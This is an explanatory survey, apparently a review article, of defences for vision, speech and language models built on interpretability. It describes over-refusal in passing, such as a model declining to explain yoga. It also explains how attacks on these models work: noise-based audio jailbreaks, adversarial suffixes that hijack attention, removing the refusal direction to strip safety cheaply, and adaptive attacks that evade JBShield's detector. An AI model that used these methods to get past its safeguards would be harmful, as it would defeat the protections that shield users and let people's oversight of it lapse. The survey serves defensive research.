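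Choosing which heads to suppress did not require a detailed interpretation of them, though. In the second paper, Liu and colleagues trained a dictionary of features for each head, much like an SAE, and scored the heads by how strongly text drives their features. They compared this ranking with the measured benefit of suppressing each head alone. The rank correlation was 0.569 on a small CLIP model and 0.350 on a larger one. Ranking the heads directly from gradients, without a dictionary, gave correlations of 0.654 and 0.403. Another dictionary-based score reached 0.712 on the small model and did about as well as the gradient ranking on the large one.

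They also found that scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words, with a correlation of 0.978 on the small model and 0.794 on the larger one. The heads evidently respond to the look of writing, whether or not it spells anything. On the small model, even a blank border picked out many of the same heads, so some of them may respond more to the edges of an image than to text.

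Many newer systems use an image encoder of this type to let a language model process images, and the repair achieves much less in these systems. In the first paper, Liu and colleagues suppressed text heads in seven of them, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, and asked questions about images with misleading words. Average accuracy rose by only 0.01 to 1.73 points. Hufe and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. These systems draw on the patch tokens as well as any class token, so a word can reach the language model by other routes. Liu and colleagues tried to allow for this by removing the heads' output to every patch, but the gains were still small.

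### How specific the explanations were

The repair based on the most specific explanation produced the largest gains. Tao and colleagues assumed only that attacks work through neurons with no visible meaning, and their defence, AmI, failed completely against a simple attack. Hufe and colleagues identified a few dozen attention heads at most, described what they attend to, and traced where they send that information. If their explanation is right, a repaired model should also be worse at reading text, and it was.

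Kulkarni and Weng's account falls in between. They define a neuron as important to a class if it raises that class's score or behaves like a detector for it. An attack that makes the model answer "dog" has to raise the score for "dog", so it will almost inevitably activate such neurons. The measurements therefore describe what a successful attack does near the end of the network but don't identify what allowed it to succeed.

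Three cases are too few to establish that specific explanations lead to better repairs, and the tests were not equally hard. Kulkarni and Weng's gain of one or two points held under nine attacks, several of which targeted the defence's known weakness. Dyslexify's much larger gain has not been tested against attacks designed to get round it.

Dyslexify also faces an easier kind of attack. A typographic attack depends on CLIP's response to writing, which a model does not need if it only has to recognise objects. The defender can therefore switch off the relevant heads for every image, without first detecting an attack. The same approach does not work against small changes to pixels, because the neurons that push a cat towards "dog" are the ones the network needs to recognise real dogs. Kulkarni and Weng's defence can switch them off only after guessing that the image is not a dog, and an attacker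 can corrupt that guess.

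## Repairing language models while they run

A developer who wants to repair a language model without retraining it can change its activations while it processes a prompt. As with the repairs to image models, some of these changes apply to every input, while others apply only when there is a sign of an attack.

### Removing attention heads from toxicity classifiers

An attacker can sometimes get an abusive comment past a moderation system, or make a harmless one look abusive, by swapping a few words for similar ones. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for the attention heads that make models vulnerable to such attacks. They trained classifiers from BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models with 144 heads each, on two collections of text. Jigsaw contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains GPT-3-generated statements about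 minority groups.

To select the heads, Furniturewala and Zubiaga set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how the loss changed. They call this activation patching, although it is a form of ablation. If the loss rises on ordinary comments, the classifier relies on that head, and if it falls on comments that have fooled the classifier, the head contributed to the error. They then switched off the two heads whose removal most reduced the loss on the comments that had fooled the classifier. These heads stay off for every comment, so the repair doesn't require a detector.

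The table compares this repair with two kinds of retraining. The attacked comments had all fooled the original classifiers, so accuracy on them starts at about zero.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, before → after (%) | Accuracy on attacked comments, before → after (%) | Attacked, after gradient-based adversarial training (%) | Attacked, after retraining with attacked comments added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
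| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9 → 94.7 | 0.0 → 66.0 | 42.7 | 65.8 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 73.1 | 69.0 | 59.1 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3 → 81.4 | 0.2 → 29.1 | 35.0 | 45.3 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2 → 85.5 | 0.0 → 29.8 | 38.7 | 58.9 |

On Jigsaw, removing two heads did at least as well as retraining and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, while retraining with attacked comments lowered it by 6 to 11 points. On ToxiGen, both kinds of retraining did better than removing heads. The top head chosen on half of the attacked comments worked equally well on the other half, to within one point, so the choice of heads did not depend on particular examples.

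The Jigsaw result overstates how well the repair works, because the repair mainly rescued non-toxic comments and only 7.9% of the comments in that test were toxic. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga raised the toxic share from 10% to 90%, RoBERTa's loss of accuracy on clean comments grew from 1.7 to 36.9 points, and its gain on attacked comments shrank from 87.1 to 9.9 points. BERT followed the same pattern. They conclude that the heads they removed detect toxicity.

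Without those heads, the classifier calls more comments harmless. This corrects harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, which made up most of the attacked set, but it does little for disguised abusive comments. The gain falls almost linearly as the toxic share rises, and the line reaches roughly zero for a test of only toxic comments. A moderator who mainly wants to stop abuse could be worse off with the repaired Jigsaw classifier than with the original.

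The ToxiGen classifiers have less of this problem. Their clean accuracy changed by less than three points at every toxic share, and they recovered at least 15% of the attacked statements when 90% were toxic. Recovery varied by group, from about 10% of attacked statements about Chinese people to over 40% of those about Native Americans, though the groups averaged only about 50 statements each.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tried the method on Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 1,024 heads. Switching off one head in its second layer raised accuracy on attacked statements from 3.3% to 40.6%. The heads that matter most for ordinary statements are in later layers, so this repair might reduce accuracy on those statements only slightly, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure this. They also did not test any of the repaired classifiers against new attacks.

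### Restoring activations in speech models

A speech language model answers spoken questions directly, and an attacker can jailbreak it by adding faint noise to a recording. Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) attacked two open models this way in *SPIRIT*. Both models refused every harmful request when the recordings were clean, but with the noise added, Qwen2-Audio complied with 79% of them on average and LLaMA-Omni with 92%.

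Their defence rests on the idea that the noise works through a minority of sensitive neurons. They measure the sensitivity of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ by how much its activation changes, on average, over the $L$ positions in the recording:

$$\Delta A_i^l = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\big|A_i^l(x_n+\delta_n) - A_i^l(x_n)\big| ,$$

where $x$ is the clean recording and $\delta$ the noise. They select the most sensitive neurons, between 0.1% and 20% of the total, and change them in one of three ways. Patching replaces each activation with its value from the clean recording. The alternatives are to set the activation to zero or to add 1 to it.

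The table shows results for the repairs on Qwen2-Audio. The answer score is another model's rating, out of 10, of Qwen2-Audio's replies to ordinary audio. The last column gives the share of words Qwen2-Audio gets wrong when it transcribes clear speech.

| Defence | Attacks blocked (%) | Answer score | Word errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 6.77 | 2.64 |
| Removing noise from the recording | 99.2 | 6.28 | 3.40 |
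| Patching 5% of neurons in the language model | 96.3 | 6.80 | 3.15 |
| Patching 20% of neurons in the language model | 99.1 | 6.83 | 3.66 |
| Patching 10% of neurons in the audio encoder | 99.9 | 6.41 | 2.86 |
| Adding 1 to 0.1% of neurons in the audio encoder | 100.0 | 5.97 | 85.93 |

The last row shows why the first column is not enough. Adding 1 to a few neurons blocked every attack, but only because the model could no longer understand speech and the scoring program counted its meaningless replies as safe.

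Patching requires the clean recording, which a defender who receives an attacked one does not have. Djanibekov and colleagues suggest approximating it with noise-removal software, and they did so when they measured how much patching harmed performance on ordinary audio. But they used the true clean recordings when they measured how many attacks patching blocked. No row for patching therefore shows results for the defence as someone would have to run it.

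The model refuses clean harmful requests, so restoring enough activations from the clean recordings was bound to bring the refusal back. It is more informative that restoring only 5% of the language model's neurons was nearly enough. A strong defence also took fewer sensitive neurons than randomly chosen ones, which supports choosing neurons by sensitivity.

Noise removal alone blocked 99.2% of the attacks, so the reason to prefer patching is its better answers to ordinary audio. The defence runs on every recording, so it needs no detector, but it triples the computation. Djanibekov and colleagues created their attacks against the undefended model and did not adapt them to the repair.

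### Damping the influence of jailbreak suffixes

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* gives evidence that suffixes act through the chat-template tokens. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers blocked attention to the suffix from various later parts of the text. The attack almost always failed when they blocked attention from the chat-template tokens, but only occasionally when they blocked it from other parts.

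They then measured how much of the information reaching those tokens came from the suffix. In each layer, attention adds a vector $Y$ to the activation at the last token before the reply. This vector is a sum of contributions from all the tokens so far. If $Y_T$ is the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$, the dominance of that group is

$$D_T = \frac{Y_T \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2} .$$

The tokens' scores add up to 1, so a suffix that scores 0.9 leaves very little for the request. Averaged over the upper half of the network, the jailbreak suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other text that the researchers appended, including a hand-written jailbreak. In some layers the suffixes supplied nearly all of $Y$ and the request supplied almost none, so the model begins its reply with little information about what the user has asked for. Suffixes that worked on more requests also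 tended to have higher dominance, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest.

A defender can't know in advance whether a prompt contains a suffix, or where it is, so the repair is applied to every prompt and covers all of the user's text. It ranks the contributions from that text to the chat-template tokens by attention score and reduces each of the top 1% to a tenth of its size.

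The researchers tested it on three models, using 1,500 attack prompts for each. About 60% of the prompts initially succeeded. The success rate fell to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen 2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by between 0.6 and 2.2 points.

This diagnosis is more specific than a list of sensitive neurons, and the repair follows directly from it. Because the diagnosis is so specific, the repair may work against only a narrow range of attacks. A hand-written jailbreak dominates attention much less than these suffixes do, so damping the top 1% of contributions may hardly affect it. The test also used suffixes from attacks on undefended models.

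### How JBShield detects and adjusts two concepts

*JBShield* (2025) describes a defence that changes a model's activations only after it finds signs of an attack. It assumes that a jailbreak activates two concepts inside the model. The harmful concept (which the paper calls "toxic") distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The jailbreak concept distinguishes jailbreaks from undisguised harmful requests of the same kind.

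The defender starts with about 30 prompts of each type: harmless requests, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. To find the harmful concept, the defender pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones and subtracts their activations at the last token. The concept's direction, $v_{\text{harm}}$, is the one that accounts for the largest part of these differences. The defender finds the jailbreak concept's direction, $v_{\text{jb}}$, in the same way, by subtracting the activations of plain harmful prompts from those of jailbreaks. The defender reads each concept in the layer where the two types of prompt used to find it differ most.

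JBShield gives a new prompt $p$ two scores:

$$s_{\text{harm}} = \cos\big(h(p)-\bar h_{\text{harmless}},\; v_{\text{harm}}\big), \qquad s_{\text{jb}} = \cos\big(h'(p)-\bar h'_{\text{harmful}},\; v_{\text{jb}}\big).$$

Here $h(p)$ and $h'(p)$ are the prompt's activations in the two chosen layers, and the barred terms are averages over the defender's examples. Each score measures whether the prompt differs from the average in the direction of the concept. JBShield flags the prompt as a jailbreak only if both scores reach their thresholds.

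Suppose both thresholds are 0.3. A plain harmful request might score 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for jailbreak. JBShield does not flag it, but the model's training should produce a refusal. A jailbreak that scores 0.5 for harm and 0.7 for jailbreak exceeds both thresholds, so JBShield flags it.

The second part of the defence then adjusts the activations:

$$h \leftarrow h + \delta_{\text{harm}}\, v_{\text{harm}}, \qquad h' \leftarrow h' - \delta_{\text{jb}}\, v_{\text{jb}} .$$

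The first adjustment strengthens the model's representation of harm, and the second weakens whatever the jailbreak added. The constants $\delta$ set the size of each change. The aim is for the model to recognise the request as harmful and refuse it in its own words. An ordinary request that stays below the thresholds passes through unchanged, but if the detector misclassifies one, the adjustments can push the model towards refusing it.

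Both adjustments helped in the original tests. The average attack success rate rose to 12% without the change to the harmful concept and to 13% without the change to the jailbreak concept. Vicuna-13B depended more on weakening the jailbreak concept, and Mistral-7B on strengthening the harmful one.

*JBShield* also reports that the defence withstood three types of attack designed to beat it. On Llama-3-8B, one of these never succeeded.

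### Attacks aimed at JBShield

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, doubted that last result because the original paper did not describe its adaptive attacks in detail and they could find no public code for the attacks. They built their own adaptive attacks for Llama-3-8B, assuming an attacker who knows everything about the model and the defence, including the concept directions and thresholds. An attack counted as successful if an automated judge rated the reply unsafe and the defence had not flagged the prompt.

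Against the detector alone, the attacks succeeded between 40.6% and 53.4% of the time. The full defence did better but still failed often. The attacks succeeded 23.5%, 27.9% and 28.9% of the time in three tests aimed at the model's last layer, and 26.3% and 30.7% of the time in two tests aimed at layer 18.

These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no candidate attack. Each test began with 100 requests, and attacks on the full defence succeeded on about 22% to 28% of all 100. This result is slightly better for the defence, but still far from the original 0%.

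Recalibrating JBShield did not help. Derya and Sunar recalibrated it with 10 to 50 example prompts of each type and attacked each version. The attacks succeeded against the full defence 26.4% to 38.0% of the time, and this rate did not fall steadily as the number of examples grew.

They blame the rule that both scores must reach their thresholds. The rule protects ordinary users from false alarms, because a prompt that is high on only one concept passes. But it also lets an attacker evade the detector by keeping just one score down. In every candidate attack that Derya and Sunar produced, one of the two concepts stayed above its threshold, and the detector still missed nearly all of them.

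This may also explain why the full defence outperformed the detector. Derya and Sunar describe each adjustment as having its own trigger, so a prompt that hides one concept would still trigger the adjustment for the other and receive half of the repair. Elsewhere they write that the adjustments apply to prompts detected as jailbreaks, but then the attacks that escaped detection should have received no repair.

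JBShield also has a limitation that applies even without adaptive attacks. It calculates a separate jailbreak direction and chooses a separate layer for each family of attack. The defender therefore needs examples of the attack in advance, and Derya and Sunar point out that detection in effect requires knowing which family the attack belongs to.

### A rebuilt detector

Derya and Sunar's replacement looks for prompts that resemble neither ordinary requests nor plain harmful ones. It uses the refusal direction, which other researchers have also used as a target for training. The detector compares the activation with that direction in three layers and at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers:

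$$F_{l,p}(x) = \cos\big(r_l,\; h_l^{(p)}(x)\big),$$

where $r_l$ is the refusal direction in layer $l$ and $p$ is the token's position. It then calculates how far these numbers lie from the typical values for harmless prompts and from those for harmful prompts. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if that number rarely varies. If the prompt is too far from both groups, the detector flags it.

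The defender needs no examples of jailbreaks. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the new detector caught all 164 attack prompts that Derya and Sunar had built against JBShield. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 133.

They also attacked the new detector with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. This is an improvement, but they tested only one model and one general method of attack, with a limit of 600 steps per prompt.

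Derya and Sunar attribute the improvement to a conflict between the attacker's aims. They argue that a prompt must move away from refusal in order to jailbreak the model, but must move towards it to look harmless to the detector. This explanation is doubtful. Harmful prompts should lie further along the refusal direction than harmless ones, but Derya and Sunar report the reverse, which suggests that a sign changed in the calculation. With either sign, moving away from refusal also moves a prompt towards the harmless group, at least in the layer where the movement happens. The attacks may instead have failed because controlling 15 numbers at once is hard.

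The detector is also weaker than JBShield on some older attacks. It caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR and 72% from AutoDAN, two methods that write readable jailbreaks. JBShield's accuracy on these was 77% and 97%. The 7% figure therefore doesn't measure the overall risk, since 42% of the PAIR prompts escaped the detector even though they weren't designed to evade it.

The rebuilt version also drops the second half of JBShield, which adjusts activations. It only flags prompts, so it is a filter based on interpretability research rather than a repair.

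### A repair with a gradual response

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, avoid a yes-or-no decision by changing activations more as a warning signal grows. The signal comes from how widely the heads in one layer spread their attention. If a head gives a share $p_i$ of its attention to each of $K$ tokens, its spread is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i .$$

This is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when every token gets an equal share. TERM averages $H$ over the end of the prompt to set a baseline, then checks whether attention becomes more diffuse during the reply. It converts the difference into a value $\eta_t$ between 0 and 1 at each new token and keeps a running average:

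$$C_t = \rho\, C_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\eta_t .$$

The constant $\rho$ controls how slowly the average forgets, so a lasting change counts for more than a brief one. Every layer of a language model adds an update to the activations it receives. TERM multiplies the update of its chosen layer by

$$\omega_t = \max(-1,\; 1-\beta C_t).$$

If $\beta$ is 2, a signal of 0.25 halves the update, 0.5 removes it and 0.75 reverses it at half strength.

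On Llama-3.1-8B, TERM raised the average share of attacks blocked across seven types from 38.1% to 97.0%. It also lowered the refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous from 5.6% to 1.4%. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B showed similar improvements. TERM kept 94.3% of the undefended model's speed.

However, the comparison with the undefended models looks unreliable. All three blocked none of the attacks that encode the request in a cipher, whereas nine other undefended models in the same paper blocked at least 91% of them. On Llama-3.1-8B, two deliberately weakened versions of TERM blocked 99% of the cipher attacks but never blocked a role-play attack that the undefended model blocked 57% of the time. Dang and colleagues say they matched the test conditions, but these results suggest that the conditions differed.

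The results for the nine other models are more believable, and the gains are mostly smaller. The share of attacks blocked rose by 0.6 to 42.4 percentage points, with a median of 6.4. On Qwen3-8B, it rose from 66.7% to 68.4%. Refusals of harmless requests increased on four of the nine models, with the largest increase on Qwen3-14B, from 2.9% to 7.4%.

TERM also makes little use of interpretability. Dang and colleagues do not explain why diffuse attention should accompany a jailbreak or what the chosen layer computes. They chose the layer where the spread of attention best separated harmful requests from school mathematics problems, but the two sets differ in many ways besides harmfulness. They leave adaptive attacks for future work.

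### What triggers each repair

| Defence | What triggers it | Effect on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Furniturewala and Zubiaga's head removal | Nothing, always on | Under 1 point of accuracy in the main tests, up to 37 points when most comments are toxic |
| SPIRIT | Nothing, always on | Slightly more word errors, three times the computation |
| Damping of suffixes | Nothing, always on | 0.6 to 2.2 points on general tests |
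| TERM | More diffuse attention, with a gradual response | More refusals on some models and fewer on others, about 6% slower |
| JBShield | Concept scores above their thresholds | No change unless a score is too high |
| Derya and Sunar's detector | An unusual pattern along the refusal direction | About 5% flagged |

A simple calculation shows how a repair inherits its detector's errors. Let $m$ be the share of attacks that the detector misses, $s$ the share of those that succeed against the unrepaired model, and $f$ the share of detected attacks that succeed in spite of the repair. The attack success rate is then

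$$m s + (1-m) f .$$

Even a perfect repair, with $f = 0$, leaves an attack success rate of $ms$. If a detector misses 42% of attacks and half of those succeed, the success rate can't fall below 21%. A defender in this position gains more from a better detector than from a better understanding of which activations to change.

False alarms matter because attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are jailbreaks. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises 4,995 false alarms, so even if it catches every jailbreak, only about 2% of the flagged requests are attacks. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on last-token activations and refuses every prompt the classifier labels malicious, so a user whose harmless prompt is flagged gets no answer. An adjustment like JBShield's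 could do less harm, since a small push towards refusal may leave the answer to a harmless question unchanged.

TERM responds gradually, but it still depends on a trigger. When Dang and colleagues removed the prompt baseline, the model refused 77.8% of the harmless requests. When they removed the running average, it refused 83.4%. Both versions still blocked over 93% of attacks, so TERM's usability depends mostly on deciding when to act.

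The three repairs that are always on have no detector for an attacker to fool. They work only if ordinary requests don't need the components they weaken, and a test can miss the harm to those requests, as the Jigsaw classifiers show. An attacker can also look for a method that avoids the weakened components, which none of the published tests of these three repairs tried. JBShield had a nearly perfect record until Derya and Sunar designed attacks specifically for it.

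## Training a model against a known attack mechanism

Repairs made while a model runs leave the weakness in its parameters, so an attacker who gets past the repair faces the original model. Developers can instead train the model itself against a known attack. If they know how successful attacks change the model's activations, they can make the same change directly and train the model to refuse anyway. This avoids the compute-heavy search for attacks that ordinary adversarial training requires.

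### The refusal direction

The clearest example uses the refusal direction, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues described in 2024 in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations $h$ at the chat-template tokens that follow each instruction. In layer $l$ and at token position $i$, the direction is a difference of means:

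$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h_i^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h_i^{(l)}(x).$$

This gives a candidate for every layer and position. For each model, they kept the candidate that best switched refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, with little effect on other behaviour. If $\hat r$ is the chosen direction scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation gives

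$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} h).$$

For example, removing the direction $(1, 0)$ from the activation $(3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction in every layer and at every token, refusal rates on harmful requests fell sharply. When they added it in a single layer, the models refused harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

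"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes an attack that edits a model's parameters so that no component can write to the refusal direction, the direction in the model's activations that controls whether it refuses. The edit cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79% of the requests. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 80%, or 23% when given its usual system prompt, which includes safety guidelines. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

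Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the direction represents, and that it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

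The 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues also suggested how some jailbreaks work. On Qwen 1.8B, an adversarial suffix lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random suffixes left it high. But they examined only one adversarial suffix on one model.

### What jailbreaks do to the direction

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens more generally by applying four attacks to 400 HarmBench requests on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. GCG uses gradients to find a gibberish suffix, PAIR has another language model rewrite the request until it works, and AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. The fourth uses fixed templates written by people.

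For each attack $A$, they took the requests on which it succeeded and measured how far it moved the activations on average:

$$r_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} h(A(x)) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} h(x).$$

They then compared this shift with the reverse of the refusal direction. For every attack and model, the two were much more similar than expected by chance in all but the earliest layers. On Llama-3 and Mistral, the cosine similarity peaked at roughly 0.5, which means that about a quarter of the shift's squared length lies along the refusal direction, so the attacks also change much else. The researchers measured only successful attacks, so the comparison doesn't show whether failed attacks suppress refusal less.

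To test cause and effect, they reran the successful jailbreaks while holding the activation along the refusal direction at its average value for plain harmful requests. This sharply reduced the success of all four attacks on all three models. Unlike in the yoga example, the models evidently still answered ordinary questions, since their scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, moved by less than 0.2 on a ten-point scale.

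The jailbreaks therefore seem to work only when the value along this direction is low, whatever else they change. This is stronger evidence than similarity alone, and it suggested a way to train the models.

### Teaching a model to refuse without the direction

Refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT, removes the refusal direction while the model processes a harmful request and trains the model to refuse anyway. The loss on harmful requests is

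$$L_{\text{harmful}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,p \log P(y \mid H(x)-R) + (1-p)\log P(y \mid H(x))\,\big].$$

Here $y$ is a refusal, $H(x)$ is the model's activations on the harmful request $x$, and $H(x)-R$ is those activations with the refusal direction removed. Yu and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5, so they remove the direction about half the time when training the model to refuse. A further term trains the model to answer harmless requests helpfully, with its activations unmodified.

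Training changes the model's activations, so the direction can move. The program therefore recalculates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. In the best settings, the program removes the direction only in the last half or three-quarters of the layers. After training, the model runs without a detector or adjustment.

The removal only approximates a jailbreak. In Llama-3, harmless requests do not have values near zero along the refusal direction, so setting a harmful request's value to zero does not make it match a harmless one. Yu and colleagues could have corrected for this during training, but in early experiments the correction slowed training and helped little.

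They also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst change an attacker could make to the activations. They ranked this direction against 99 random directions by how much each weakened refusal, and refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. This is a weak test, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions will rarely affect refusal much. Comparing it with a change found by gradient search would have been a harder test.

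### Robustness, cost and over-refusal

The table compares ReFAT with other training methods that Yu and colleagues tested. Ordinary refusal training uses the same data as ReFAT but never removes the refusal direction. R2D2 trains on GCG suffixes that it keeps updating, continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs input token embeddings, and latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations inside the network. The three model columns show the attack success rate averaged over the four prompt attacks. The next column shows the success rate when the attacker suppresses the refusal direction inside the model. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes relative to ordinary refusal training.

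| Training | Llama-3 (%) | Mistral (%) | Gemma (%) | Direction suppressed: Llama-3 / Mistral / Gemma (%) | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 70.9 | 34.8 | 53.3 / 85.6 / 92.8 | – |
| Refusal training | 16.5 | 41.6 | 26.5 | 50.8 / 70.0 / 44.2 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 12.4 | 27.2 | – | 43.9 / 44.6 / – | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 9.2 | 27.0 | 12.0 | 36.5 / 67.2 / 64.4 | 11 / 11 |
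| LAT | 9.0 | – | – | 45.0 / – / – | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 7.8 | 18.4 | 9.2 | 10.4 / 21.1 / 18.8 | 1.5 / 1 |

The comparison with refusal training isolates the effect of removing the direction. On Llama-3, refusal training alone barely reduced the success rate of prompt attacks, while ReFAT halved it.

ReFAT's lead over other adversarial training is less consistent. It is clear on Mistral but small on Llama-3, where LAT did better against GCG (9.1% versus 13.3%) and ReFAT did better against PAIR (11.5% versus 20.7%). The gap is much wider when the attacker suppresses the refusal direction, but ReFAT's training used almost exactly that attack and the other methods' training did not. Yu and colleagues also tuned ReFAT's settings but kept the defaults for R2D2 and CAT, after finding that small changes often made those methods much worse.

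The reduction in computation is easier to establish. ReFAT needs about a thousandth as many forward and backward passes as R2D2, and a ninth as many as CAT or LAT. Yu and colleagues report a 1,700-fold reduction relative to R2D2, which fits the count of forward passes alone. The reduction comes directly from the diagnosis of the attack mechanism, which lets ReFAT average a few dozen activations instead of searching for a damaging perturbation.

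ReFAT caused little over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share of questions answered rose from 97.2% to 97.6% on Llama-3, but fell from 92.4% to 88.4% on Mistral and from 89.2% to 88.7% on Gemma. Refusal training caused the same drop on Mistral, so removing the direction did not add to it. The test was favourable, though, because the training data included 150 other XSTest examples. The preprint, *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), also reports that the models refused at most 0.1% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test.

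Yu and colleagues found that some GCG prompts still made the trained Llama-3 give harmful information, answering in Italian or in very colloquial English. They had calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, so it may not capture how the model recognises harm in other kinds of language. They suggest using more varied instructions.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further with the DeepRefusal method. It removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training, so the model must learn to restore refusal at many points in the computation. It also trains the model to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply, because many models keep going once they have started to comply. Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal reduced attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks.

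Yu and colleagues recalculate the direction throughout training, but Xie and colleagues calculate it once before training and keep it fixed, because they found that recalculated directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. Their choice guarantees that the direction controlled refusal in the original model, but the model might come to refuse through a different mechanism during training.

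### Latent adversarial training

Other methods train on activations without any account of how jailbreaks work. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, search for a damaging change to the activations on each harmful request. Let $f$ be the part of the network before the change and $g$ the part after it. The search finds

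$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big),$$

where $\tilde y$ is a harmful reply. The training program then updates the model to give a refusal $y$ with $\delta^{*}$ in place. This is the nested problem of Mądry and colleagues, moved from the input to the activations. The researchers changed four evenly spaced layers, which they settled on by trial and error.

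On Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. The success rate of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, and its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The lower attack success rates can't be attributed to LAT alone, because the model was also trained on perturbed embeddings. Yu and colleagues measured a GCG success rate of 9.1% on the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, but the two groups used different requests and different automated judges, so their rates can't be compared.

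LAT can also leave a weakness that its search does not cover. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that after LAT, two directions accounted for about 75% of the variation in the differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests, noticeably more than in the comparison models. Removing the model's own refusal direction also damaged refusal more after LAT than after plain safety training or training on perturbed embeddings. LAT seems to have concentrated refusal in fewer directions. This fits Yu and colleagues' result that suppressing the refusal direction defeated the LAT model 45% of the time.

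### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, start from harmful replies instead of attacks. Their method takes its name from the electrical device and does not require anyone to find a circuit in the model. It trains the model so that its activations while producing harmful text no longer resemble the original ones:

$$L = c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\lVert h_{\text{old}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\rVert .$$

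The first term pushes the activations on harmful text $x_s$ to a right angle with their old values. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text $x_r$ where they were. The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ shift the emphasis from the first term to the second during training. If an attack gets the model to start a harmful reply, the model should be unable to continue it coherently. Xie and colleagues criticise the model for often producing gibberish instead of a clear refusal.

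Zou and colleagues argued that this defence protects against unforeseen attacks because every attack must eventually make the model produce harmful text. The average success rate across nine attacks and plain harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. The refusal rate for ordinary requests from real users rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3.

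Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later attacked the same two models by changing the input embeddings directly. They succeeded on 100% of requests, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for this kind of attack. The attack requires access to the model's parameters, so Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistic for closed models. It also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers.

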